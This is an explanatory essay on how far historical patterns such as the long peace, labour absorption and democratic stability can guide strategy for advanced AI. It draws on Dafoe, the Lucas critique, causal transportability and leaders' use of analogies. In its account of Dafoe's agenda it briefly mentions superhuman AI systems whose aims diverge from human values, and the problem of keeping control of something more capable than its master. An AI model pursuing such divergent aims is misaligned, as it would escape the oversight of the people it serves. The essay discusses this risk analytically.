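# Historical Precedent and Unprecedented Social Outcomes in AI Strategy

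## What the question is and why AI raises it

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and others should do to make the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence go well. People who work on it have to guess how societies will behave in conditions that no society has yet faced. They often start from history because they have nothing better to use, but they disagree about how much they can learn from it.

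A planner in a defence ministry must advise her government on the next twenty years. She assumes that the great powers, the handful of states that can exert influence across the globe, will not go to war with one another, because they have not fought a major war with one another in the eighty-one years since the Second World War ended in September 1945. That peace held through the Cuban missile crisis, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. By 1984 the world had already gone longer without a war between major powers than at any time since the Roman Empire.

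Suppose that the peace lasted partly because no country could find another's missile submarines, so anyone who launched a nuclear attack could expect one in return. Suppose too that AI makes the submarines easy to find by sifting satellite images and data from underwater sensors. The eighty-one years of peace would then be much weaker evidence about the next twenty. The planner could not learn this from the list of years without a war, because she would also need to know why the peace had lasted.

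### The three patterns

The planner is relying on the long peace, the absence of major war between great powers since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period in 1986, and scholars have since credited the peace to nuclear deterrence, trade and the spread of democracy, among other things.

People who plan for the economy rely on a different regularity, called labour absorption. In the past, workers displaced by machines tended to find other paid work, so employment did not fall in the long run. This pattern goes back about two centuries, to the industrial revolution. Many individual workers lost their trades and never regained their old wages, but the economy as a whole kept employing people, partly through new work, meaning jobs and tasks created by new technology or rising incomes.

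Rich democracies have seldom collapsed into dictatorship, which is a reassuring precedent for domestic politics. But few countries were both rich and democratic before the twentieth century, so most of the evidence dates from after 1945, and the record is shorter than people tend to assume.

Each of the three patterns has doubters, and some statisticians think eighty years is too short a period to tell a real decline in war from luck. All three are also good news, so a planner who takes them for granted will spend little on preparing for one of them to fail.

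### Analogies, base rates and causes

If a colleague challenged the planner to defend her assumption, she might use a historical analogy, an inference that a present case will turn out like a past one because the two are alike in some respects. She might say that the United States and the Soviet Union built enormous arsenals and frightened each other for forty years but never fought directly, and that the rivalry between the United States and China over AI will go the same way. The analogy is appealing because she can study in detail what leaders did at each step of a crisis. But she has only one past case, and any two cases resemble each other in some ways and differ in others. She can't tell from the analogy alone which differences matter.

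She could also count past wars to get a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class, a set of past cases chosen as comparable to the present one. If she counts from 1945, she finds no great-power wars in 81 years, a raw frequency of zero, though nobody believes the true risk is zero. If she counts from 1900 and includes only the two world wars, she finds two in 127 years. Assuming the same risk every year, the chance of another within twenty years would be about 27%. American and Chinese troops also fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so she has to decide whether China was a great power at the time. Her estimate depends almost entirely on which cases she chooses.

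A causal explanation states what produced an outcome, and it comes with scope conditions, the circumstances that must hold for it to apply. If the long peace rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, then the planner should expect it to last as long as both sides keep that ability. She can monitor the forces that provide it, such as missile submarines, instead of relying on how long the peace has already lasted.

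Knowing why a historical pattern held is the most useful kind of knowledge for AI strategy and the hardest to get. Nuclear weapons, expanding trade and the growing number of democracies could each help explain why there has been no world war since 1945, but they all belong to the same decades, and nobody can rerun those decades without one of them. It is also hard to predict whether workers displaced by AI will find new jobs. For two centuries machines have left many tasks that people could do better or more cheaply, and economists have no data on a modern economy in which that is no longer so. Such an economy lies outside the range of conditions observed so far. Past data give no direct guidance there, because a pattern that holds without exception within that range can fail just beyond it.

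### How the question entered AI strategy

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, did much to bring this problem into AI strategy after studying peace. On his website, he calls the peace among liberal countries "one of the most important phenomena for the wellbeing of humanity" and lists papers from 2011 to 2020 on democracy, capitalism and votes for women as possible causes. He was used to asking why a peace had held, which the planner did not ask.

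Allan Dafoe described his move to AI in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). For years he had ended conversations about AI by telling friends not to worry, since machines still played the board game Go worse than people did. In 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that showed this was no longer true, and he dropped his plan to wait for tenure before working on AI. He gave the Atari game Frostbite as a clearer example of a misleading record. From 2013 to the middle of 2015 programs could barely play it, and extending that trend would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100. Programs passed that level by the end of 2015. He added that other games showed steadier progress, so Frostbite shows only that a smooth trend can break without much warning.

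He saw no base rate for the arrival of human-level AI. People have never watched machine intelligence emerge and have no other civilisations to count, so they cannot form "a good frequentist estimate", a probability taken from how often something has happened. He still recommended case studies of past attempts to control or share powerful technology, such as the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but warned that these analogies were imperfect.

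Later in 2018 Dafoe, in *AI Governance* (2018), set out a research agenda for the field. He named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- robust totalitarianism, in which power shifts from publics to leaders;
- great-power war, possibly nuclear, that starts through a preventive attack, by accident or because events outrun the people in charge;
- superhuman AI systems whose aims do not fully match human values;
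- the slow erosion of values, as competitors give up what they care about in order to keep pace.

Two of these, concerning war and democracy, bear directly on the patterns. Dafoe's mechanisms for war were large first-strike advantages, sudden shifts in power, new destructive capabilities, and crises that escalate faster than people can manage. He saw surveillance, automated persuasion and autonomous weapons as threats to democracy. Dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, but autonomous weapons could remove that need. He also allowed that personal AI advisers and better tools for organising might strengthen citizens instead.

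The agenda treats labour under a separate heading. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital, was already declining, and Dafoe expected AI to push it down further. He wrote that it should become ever smaller with human-level AI, and that inequality would rise because ownership of capital is more unequal than earning power. The agenda catalogues mechanisms and open questions, and Dafoe states in the preface that it concentrates on extreme risks, so it is not a balanced forecast. He also lists, among views on AI safety, the expectation that humanity will probably muddle through as it has with nuclear weapons, which is an argument from precedent.

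Dafoe's 2022 chapter *AI Governance*, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, argued more fully that the net effect of new technology over the past two centuries had been good for labour and for liberal institutions. But this arguably depended on how far both complemented the technology, economically and militarily, and that "may not continue indefinitely". Two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. A loom needs an operator, and a better loom makes each hour of the operator's work worth more. An industrial economy needs educated workers, and a state that depends on their output, taxes and military service has reason to keep them on its side.

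The chapter also considers the obvious objection that long-run trends have favoured humanity even though states and firms competed fiercely, so it is unclear why competition would turn malign now. Dafoe replied that earlier technological revolutions did not obviously improve people's lives, citing the adoption of farming in the Neolithic period. He added that the gains after the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more productive and national power came to depend on an educated, free and supportive citizenry. AI could end the trend if it drastically reduced the value of human labour and also reduced governments' need for their citizens' support.

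The argument depends mainly on the second reply, which makes the two-hundred-year trend conditional and specifies the conditions. The reply does not establish that these conditions caused the trend, as Dafoe acknowledges by writing "arguably", or settle whether AI will meet them. He noted that past aids to thinking have had mixed effects. Calculating machines replaced the people who did sums for a living but made other mathematical skills more valuable.

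Dafoe also drew on precedent in this chapter, proposing three ways of looking at AI, each with its own reference class. As a general purpose technology, AI belongs with steam engines and electricity, which caused much disruption and made countries richer. As an information technology, it belongs with the printing press and the telegraph, whose political effects were hard to predict. As an intelligence technology, an innovation in the ability to solve cognitive tasks, it belongs with bureaucracies, markets and the advisers of kings, where the recurring problem is keeping control of something more capable than its master. He thought this last class was the least developed in the literature and arguably the most important. A planner who compares AI to electricity will worry less than one who compares it to royal advisers.

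### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI now does a substantial share of some kinds of skilled work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, updated a widely shared chart of the longest tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks took human testers. The original chart showed that length doubling every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Their performance is uneven, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026)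 reported that they managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for the software that runs finished models. Models' judgment also lags. According to Newsroom America, they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

These figures are relevant to only one of Dafoe's two conditions, the value of human labour, and only in software and research. Even there, a machine that can do a task may still make the people who work with it more productive. The figures are no evidence about whether governments will need their citizens less or whether submarines will stay hidden. Dafoe also expected AI to change politics and the economy faster than most earlier general purpose technologies had. A capability that doubles every four months fits that expectation better than a slow-growing one would, though firms and governments may take far longer to change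 than the models do.

### The main answers

People who think precedent is still a good guide point to the poor record of those who announced its end, including the confident predictions of nuclear apocalypse that Dafoe himself counts as mistaken. Those who think it is becoming less reliable reply that AI may be the first technology able to replace people as workers, soldiers and officials together, which would remove the conditions that sustain all three patterns at about the same time. A third group holds that the answer depends on which causes change, so it may differ between patterns. For example, the long peace could continue after displaced workers stop finding new jobs, provided each side's submarines stay hidden, and workers could keep finding jobs even if the submarines became detectable.

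## When a past pattern can be expected to hold: the theory

A long run of similar outcomes is weaker evidence than it looks. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the standard example in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell was writing about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He thought repetition alone makes animals and people expect more of the same, whether or not they know what causes the repetition.

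Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success, after n successes in n trials, at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A chicken that applied this rule to its daily meals would be 92% sure of its next meal after ten days and 99% sure after a hundred, so it would be most confident on the morning it was killed. The rule assumes that the same process produces every day's outcome, and the chicken cannot check that by counting meals. A man who keeps chickens as pets and a man who fattens them for the table both feed them every day, so even a thousand meals would not help the chicken tell which man it has.

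David Hume raised this worry before Russell did. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he observed that reasoning from experience assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Nobody can prove this assumption from experience without relying on it. But Hume's doubt applies equally to tomorrow's sunrise and the long peace, so it can't help a forecaster choose between precedents. Russell's remark that the chicken needed "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" is more useful. A regularity lasts as long as whatever causes it, so a forecaster needs some idea of the cause.

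### Lucas and the change of rules

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published almost a century of British data in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. By the 1960s economists had built similar relations into their forecasting models, which implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* why this prediction could fail even if economists had measured the relation perfectly.

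In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of her own product rise. Customers may want more of it, in which case she should produce more, or all prices may be rising together, in which case she should not. She can't observe the general price level directly, so she compares the rise with the inflation she expected and treats part of any surprise as real demand. Across the whole economy this gives

output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

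where b measures how strongly sellers respond. Say b is one half and everyone expects 2% inflation. In a year when inflation turns out to be 4%, output runs 1% above trend. As long as inflation averages 2%, an economist who plots the data will find that each extra point of inflation comes with half a point of extra output, year after year. Suppose the government then aims for 4% inflation for good. Sellers come to expect 4%, the surprise disappears, and output goes back to trend. The country has more inflation and nothing to show for it. The strength of the response, b, can change too. When general prices become more volatile, sellers put more of any price rise down to inflation and respond less.

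More data from the years of 2% inflation would only have made the economist more confident in the wrong answer. Lucas's general argument, known as the Lucas critique, was that economic relations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the rules people expect to face, so a change of rules will change the relations. Lucas showed that the errors could be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit for investment affected firms, assuming that firms thought the credit was permanent. Lucas calculated that if firms instead expected a credit that was usually absent for five years and then available for one, its effect on the equipment they wanted would be about four and a half times as large as under that assumption, because they would rush to buy while it lasted. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce that figure somewhat.

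He also accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations as errors appeared, which helped them follow a relation as it drifted but not predict where it would go. The models roughly predicted the first phase of the early 1970s inflation but missed the adverse shift that followed. An economist who refits a model of AI and jobs every quarter could likewise forecast next spring well and 2040 very badly.

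Lucas was writing about government policy and mentioned technological change only in a footnote, as a separate reason why economic relations drift. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) extends the critique to technology, with the claim that relations between effort and results in schools before digital teaching may not hold after it. On that account, inference is still possible, but it is conditional on the regime that produced the data. The same reasoning applies to labour absorption. The record of the past two centuries reflects the decisions of firms that hired people because people were the cheapest way to get many new tasks done. If people stop being the cheapest way, firms have a reason to decide differently.

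Lucas had proved that an old relation can fail when the rules change, but not how soon. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, changed its policy sharply to bring inflation down, which made a good test of the Lucas critique. Olivier Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that the change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, though the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift substantially.

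Economists responded to Lucas by building models from individual decisions and market equilibrium, as *Economic World Model* (2026) recounts. They hoped that people's tastes and the available technology would stay the same when policy changed, so that models built on them would still hold. This helps less with AI, because AI changes the technology. Modellers also still need data to set the numerical values in their models. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which AI and robots shift income from workers to owners, and takes the rate at which rich households avoid wealth taxes from studies of existing taxes. Those households might behave quite differently when most income comes from machines. Wossnig presents the results as conditional comparisons, not forecasts.

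### Carrying a finding to a new setting

The critique is a warning and does not tell a forecaster when she may use an old finding. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim took up that question in *External Validity* (2014) and pointed out why researchers tend to avoid it. Researchers look prudent when they list the ways a finding might fail elsewhere, but they invite attack when they state the assumptions under which it would hold. The same incentives exist in AI strategy, where it is easy to say that AI may change everything and much harder to say which past findings will still hold.

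Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works at each age. Doctors in New York, where people are older on average, want to know what it would do there. If the treatment works equally well at a given age in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles result for each age and weight it by how common that age is in New York:

P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_old(y | do(x), z) × P_new(z)

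Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment, and do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately, as in a trial, rather than just observing who happens to take it. The variable z is age, or whatever condition alters the effect. The effect in the new setting is the effect at each value of z, learned in the old setting, multiplied by the frequency of that value in the new setting and summed over all values.

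In a made-up example, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among people under 50 and by 5 points among older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average gain there is 15.5 points. If 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, the average gain in New York is 11 points. The treatment has the same effect within each age group in both cities, and the averages differ only because the age mix does.

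A forecaster could use the same method on the three patterns. Suppose crises turn into wars more often when one side fears losing its second-strike capability, and suppose AI makes that fear more common. The old average would then be wrong, but if the past contains enough crises with and without that fear, she can reweight them to fit the new conditions.

#### Choosing the right z

The reweighting can go wrong if z only stands in for the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim replaced age with language skill, which doesn't affect the treatment but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers simply learn language skills younger, people in the two cities may differ in skill but not in age. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If the skill gap reflects a real difference in age, an adjustment may be necessary. Data on skill, treatment and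 outcome look the same in both cases, so the doctors have to know how the difference arose.

This problem could mislead someone who relies on the past survival of rich democracies. Suppose wealth protects democracy only through the condition Dafoe named, the state's need for educated and supportive citizens. AI could make a country much richer while removing that need. A forecaster who reweighted the record by income would then predict a safer democracy just as it lost that protection.

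Pearl and Bareinboim handle such cases with a diagram of causes and effects. The analyst marks every mechanism that might differ between the two settings, and mathematical rules then determine whether the remaining shared mechanisms are enough to carry the finding across. If she marks every mechanism, nothing carries across, so someone who believes that AI will change how everything in society works can't use history as evidence, even for their fears about AI. Marking none assumes that the future will work like the past. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which mechanisms to mark, and data from the old setting can't settle that. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions* (2019) explains that researchers can in principle test whether a trial covers the kinds of people in the target population, but can't use the observed data to test whether people of the same kind would respond alike.

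Even a good randomised trial does not settle when its result can be expected to hold again. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2017), Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright argued that trials help build scientific knowledge only alongside other methods, including theory, that aim to discover "why things work". There are no randomised trials of world peace, so the need for these other methods is greater there.

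#### When z lies outside the observed range

The formula needs an effect for every value of z that occurs in the new setting. If one of those values never occurred in the old setting, its effect is missing. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) gives the example of a trial that enrolled only people with a body mass index above 35. Its results can't be applied to people below 35 if weight changes how the treatment works. Sometimes only a combination of values is missing. In the trial examined in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025), the difficult cases were Hispanic women with a history of using both amphetamines and benzodiazepines. AI may likewise bring together conditions that have occurred only separately in the past.

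Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, created such a gap on purpose. They took a trial in which some people received text messages offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and others received messages about walk-in testing. They removed all the women from the data, which left 1,016 men. Within six weeks, 53% of the men offered kits had taken a test, against 21% of the others, a difference of 32 percentage points. They then asked what effect offering kits would have at a clinic where 57% of the patients were women. Leaving aside differences in age, and with no information about women, offering kits could do anything from lowering the testing rate by 44 points to raising it by 71.

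Zivich and colleagues compared three ways to handle the lack of data on women. The clinic could ask only about men, which leaves its staff with no guidance on most of their patients. It could assume that gender makes no difference and apply the men's results to women. Or it could model how women would respond, using outside knowledge such as other studies or a panel of experts, and try a range of plausible values. Zivich and colleagues preferred the model. They pointed out that the first two options also amount to using a model, one in which the extra adjustment for women is exactly zero, so leaving the gap alone is a strong assumption even though it looks cautious.

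The model gave accurate answers in the test when the researchers supplied it with accurate outside information, which they took from data they had set aside. Nobody forecasting the effects of AI will have such data. For labour absorption, z might be the amount of work that people can still do better or more cheaply than machines. An economist who assumes that displaced workers would fare as well with very little such work as they did with plenty is making the same mistake as using the men's results to predict the women's.

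Fitting past data more closely does not make predictions outside the range of that data reliable. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng fitted a straight line and a curve to the same points, all with x between 1 and 2. The two fitted almost equally well, so either could be used to predict within that range. Further out, their predictions were very different. The usual margins of error did not reflect this disagreement, because statisticians calculate them on the assumption that the chosen model is correct. King and Zeng also give the example of a model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to a salary, which implies that fifty more years would add $50,000.

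King and Zeng proved in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) that the further a question lies from the data, the more the answer can depend on the choice of model. Their tests measure that distance without using a model. When they applied the tests to published research on the effects of democracy, they found that many scholars were asking questions far from their data and drawing conclusions from their modelling assumptions. The central finding of a well-known study of United Nations peacebuilding had the same problem. These scholars were asking about ordinary recent history, so a forecaster asking about advanced AI should expect to be even further from the data.

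### Reference classes and the case for base rates

The planner's estimate of the risk of war depended on which cases she counted. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it arises even inside the observed range. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (2025), retell a puzzle about a rodeo where only ten of the thousand people there paid. The crowd includes ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if you count him as one of the crowd, 10% as a scout, and 33% as a Canadian.

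The natural rule of using the narrowest class with reliable data is hard to apply to Alfred, because the narrowest class contains only him. The counts still settle his case. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. Counts rarely settle questions about great-power politics this way. A forecaster can count all states, nuclear-armed states, or rival pairs of nuclear-armed states, and each successive class is more relevant but smaller.

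Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that part of the problem goes away once people accept that every probability is a probability given something. On this view, war has a probability only given some condition, such as that the states have nuclear weapons or that they trade. He conceded that someone who has to act still needs to know which of these probabilities to rely on.

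Roth and Tolbert show how to resolve disagreements between models when there are many cases. If two models disagree about thousands of hospital patients, their owners can check what happened to those patients and correct at least one model. Two equally well-supported models therefore can't keep disagreeing widely. This method doesn't work for a single patient or a single transition to advanced AI, because there aren't thousands of outcomes to check.

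Many forecasters would object to reasoning from causes instead of counting cases, because causal stories are easy to invent and often wrong. Someone clever can always find a cause for a past pattern and a way for AI to remove it. Several theories hold, for instance, that rulers create democracy on purpose, to head off a revolution or raise an army. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman checked such theories against every transition to democracy from 1800 to 2015. Some cases fitted, such as King Frederick VII of Denmark's decision to accept a constitution in 1848, but Treisman blamed rulers' mistakes for others. If rulers often gave up power by accident, then a theory that democracy survives because rulers need their citizens is at best a partial account, and a forecast that AI will end democracy by removing that need is less certain than it sounds.

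This is a good reason to start from the base rate and depart from it only as far as the evidence for a change justifies. Researchers have tested in experiments how well people forecast this way. But a forecaster who counts wars only from 1945 because nuclear weapons arrived then is already assuming that those weapons changed the likelihood of war. In practice nobody uses base rates or causal reasoning alone, and the useful disagreement is about how much weight to give each.

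### Mixing a base rate with a causal argument

Suppose some disaster has happened about once a century, a rate of 1% a year. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A forecaster's colleague argues that AI removes one of the things that kept the disaster rare. The forecaster finds the argument plausible but not proven, and can also think of ways AI might make the disaster less likely. She gives 50% weight to no change, 30% to a tripled rate and 20% to a halved one.

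| Assumption | Weight | Yearly rate | Chance over 30 years | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 1% | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| Tripled | 30% | 3% | 59.9% | 18.0% |
| Halved | 20% | 0.5% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| Total | 100% | | | 33.8% |

Her answer is about 34%, well above the 26% of someone who ignores the argument and far below the 60% of someone who is sure of it. More than half of that 34% comes from the tripled rate, which she thinks is probably wrong, so the tripled rate matters more to a planner deciding what to prepare for than its weight suggests.

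The weights are judgements, and the answer depends on them. If she put 60% on the tripled rate, 30% on no change and 10% on the halved rate, she would get about 45%. Writing the numbers down at least lets her colleague see which one they disagree about. Waiting would teach her little, because even at 3% a year there is a 74% chance that a decade passes without the disaster. Ten years without it would lower her weight on the tripled rate only from 30% to about 26%.

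In the example, tripling is a guess about how much the missing cause mattered. If that cause has always been present, no one can tell from the record whether the rate would triple or rise a hundredfold without it. She would have to widen her range of guesses and admit that they come from theory.

### Four questions to ask of a precedent

1. *What is the pattern?* "No war between great powers since 1945" and "no use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945" cover the same years and could have different causes. Employment can hold up while the labour share falls. A forecaster should state the pattern precisely enough to recognise a failure.

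2. *What caused it?* There will usually be several candidates, and she should write down how good the evidence is for each. The weaker that evidence, the more she should lean on the base rate.

3. *Which cause does AI change?* She should say by what means, and in which direction, since AI might strengthen a cause as well as weaken it. Better warning systems could make a surprise attack harder, for example. If AI leaves all the important causes alone, the precedent keeps its force however impressive the technology is.

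4. *Has that cause ever varied before?* Oil money has at times freed governments from relying on their citizens' taxes, so there is a record of how such governments behave, and a forecaster can learn from it. Where the cause has never varied, as with a modern economy's need for human work, she has only theory, models and judgement to go on, and her margin of error should be much wider.

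## How leaders and forecasters have reasoned from past cases

Leaders in a crisis remember a past case that looks similar and act on it, rarely asking what caused the past pattern and whether that cause is still present. Historians and political scientists have traced this habit in declassified records, and psychologists have measured how well people forecast when they use past cases more carefully.

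### Leaders and the last war

The historian Ernest May published *"Lessons" of the Past* in 1973. According to History News Network's *History and Military Policy*, the book argues that policymakers naturally look to history but "ordinarily use history badly", because they extrapolate from one past case, usually a recent one. Franklin Roosevelt planned the peace after the Second World War with Woodrow Wilson's failures after the First in mind. May thought this led him to worry too much about a revival of Germany and Japan and too little about the Soviet Union.

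May's best-known case is Korea. In June 1950 American policy was to keep US troops out of any fighting there. When North Korea invaded the South, President Truman dropped that policy within days because the invasion reminded him of the 1930s, when Japan's seizure of Manchuria, Italy's attack on Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria had gone unopposed. May thought Truman had replaced a considered judgement with a maxim. The decision may still have been right, since South Korea survived. In 2021, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that the American mistake came earlier, when Washington cut its forces in Korea to a token presence and so failed to deter the attack.

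In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why some cases come to mind easily. People learn most from events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and from events that had large consequences for their country. They also pay more attention to what happened than to why, so they expect the same outcome without considering whether the same conditions hold.

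Later work supports Jervis on the importance of experience but suggests that it is hard to predict what anyone will learn from it. Basha i Novosejt and McNulty studied three advisers who helped to escalate the Vietnam War and found that the Second World War had shaped them in different ways. One of them, Walt Rostow, who had helped choose bombing targets in Europe, later pressed for bombing North Vietnam. Another, Roger Hilsman, who had fought alongside guerrillas in Burma, preferred counter-insurgency.

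Leaders who try too hard to avoid repeating one failure can cause another. British and French leaders thought that rigid diplomacy had caused the war of 1914, so they conciliated Germany in the 1930s, which ended in the Munich agreement of 1938. Their successors resolved never to repeat Munich, and in 1956 the British prime minister Anthony Eden, who saw Egypt's President Nasser as another Hitler, sent troops to Suez and had to withdraw them. Kramer and Muttreja (2022), in *International relations*, report that the historian Harold James found a similar pattern in finance. The responses to the crises of 1931, 1997 and 2008 looked successful at first, but each time the effort to avoid old mistakes helped make the next crisis possible.

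Analogies have also helped. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy rejected an air strike and chose a naval blockade, partly because he worried about repeating the blunders of 1914 and carrying out a Pearl Harbor in reverse. Levy points out in *Learning and foreign policy* that Kennedy also invoked Munich during the crisis, so he drew on precedents for both caution and firmness.

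### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

The fullest study of how leaders use analogies is *Analogies at War* (Khong 1992). Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, interviewed senior officials and read newly declassified documents to explain why the United States sent large ground forces to Vietnam in 1965.

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers debated whether to send another 100,000 troops to Vietnam. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, replied that staying out carried the greater risk of a world war, and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

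Khong writes an analogy of this kind as AX:BX::AY:BY. A past event A and a present event B share a feature X, and A had an outcome Y, so the speaker infers that B will have it too. For Lodge, the shared feature was Western indolence and the outcome was world war. The inference holds only if X caused Y. Khong (2021) points out in *Beware of Munich* that nobody knows whether a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938, so the lesson depends on an event that never happened.

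Khong's main claim is that analogies influence decisions. An official who accepted the Munich analogy had answers to six questions: what kind of problem Vietnam was, how much was at stake, what to do, whether that would succeed, whether it was morally right, and what dangers came with it. Without the analogy, he would have had to work out each answer from messy reports about villages and coups. During the deliberations, Johnson wrote in a note to himself that giving in would be "another Munich". His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him.

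Three analogies mattered most, and they pointed in different directions.

| Past case | What happened | What it implied for 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France gave way to Hitler, and a larger war followed | Fight now, though the case gives no guidance on how |
| Korea, 1950–53 | American troops saved the South, but China entered the war when they advanced far into the North | Send troops, expect to hold the South, and avoid provoking China |
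| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese communists besieged and defeated a French garrison, and France left | Expect to lose, and get out |

Khong gave the Korean analogy the most weight because it explains both Johnson's decision to send troops and his refusal to call up the reserves or invade the North. The Munich analogy explains only the decision to fight. Ball relied on Dien Bien Phu, and he turned out to be closer to right than his opponents. The United States lost the war, and more than 50,000 of its soldiers died.

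Khong uses cognitive psychology to explain why the less accurate analogy prevailed. People pick past cases that come to mind easily and look similar on the surface. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries divided into a communist north and a non-communist south, and several of Johnson's advisers had handled Korea themselves. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been the State Department's senior official for the Far East in 1950. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government during its war in Indochina, so the French defeat was as vivid to him as Korea was to Rusk. Once people adopt an analogy, they also interpret new information to fit it.

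Sceptics reply that leaders often choose a policy for other reasons and then find a precedent to win support for it, as E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* observes. Khong tested this by counting analogies in private meetings as well as public speeches, and by checking which option each analogy would have favoured. The private evidence is more convincing because Johnson's advisers had no voters to impress in those meetings, though they were still trying to persuade one another. Hemmer's *Which Lessons Matter?* compares American decisions in the Iran hostage crisis and the later Iran-Contra affair, and concludes that analogies played a somewhat different role in each.

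Khong writes that historical analogies have generally led policymakers astray, and May thought much the same. But scholars are drawn to disasters and have little reason to write books about quiet successes that owed something to a good analogy. Studies of famous failures can show how analogies mislead, but they can't establish how often this happens.

### A crisis without a close precedent

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's new rulers backed the students instead of removing them. Many officials in President Carter's administration thought nothing like it had happened before. The political scientist David Patrick Houghton studied the crisis in a 1996 article and later in a book, *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis*. In a review, Lynch (2002) describes the book's central question as how leaders reason about a problem that seems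 almost entirely new.

Houghton found that officials used more analogies in novel situations. During the Iran hostage crisis, Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, recalled the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Its crew came home after eleven months of talks, so he recommended patience. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, recalled the Israeli raid of 1976 that freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, and he favoured a rescue. Carter negotiated first and then ordered a rescue attempt in April 1980, which failed and killed eight American servicemen. The hostages came home the following January after further negotiations.

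The students were reasoning from a precedent too. According to *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006), they feared "another 1953", when an American-backed coup restored the Shah's power. American officials who knew only their own analogies were poorly placed to understand why the students acted.

President Ford had earlier drawn the opposite lesson from the *Pueblo*. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, he and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, thought of the *Pueblo* and wanted above all to avoid another drawn-out negotiation. They sent in the military, and more rescuers died than there were hostages. Ford's administration focused on how long the crew seized in 1968 had been held, while Vance focused on the fact that they came home alive.

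### Earlier claims that precedent had expired

Some thinkers have instead argued that a new technology or a new kind of economy had made the record of past wars obsolete. Three are worth examining because they made causal arguments that later events tested.

Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway builder, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. He argued that magazine rifles, smokeless powder and quick-firing artillery would let defenders kill attackers at long range, so soldiers would dig in and neither side could win quickly. He expected the war to become a contest of endurance that drained treasuries, starved cities and ended in revolution. An English edition of 1899 was titled *Is War Now Impossible?*, and Bloch answered that it was, except as an act of suicide.

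Bloch predicted the course of the next war much better than people who relied on precedent. Many officers in 1914 expected a short war like those of 1866 and 1870, but the war brought trenches, four years of attrition, and revolutions in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Bloch was wrong about whether the war would happen at all, or at least he put too much faith in leaders' ability to see what he saw. He also underestimated how long industrial states could keep paying for such a war.

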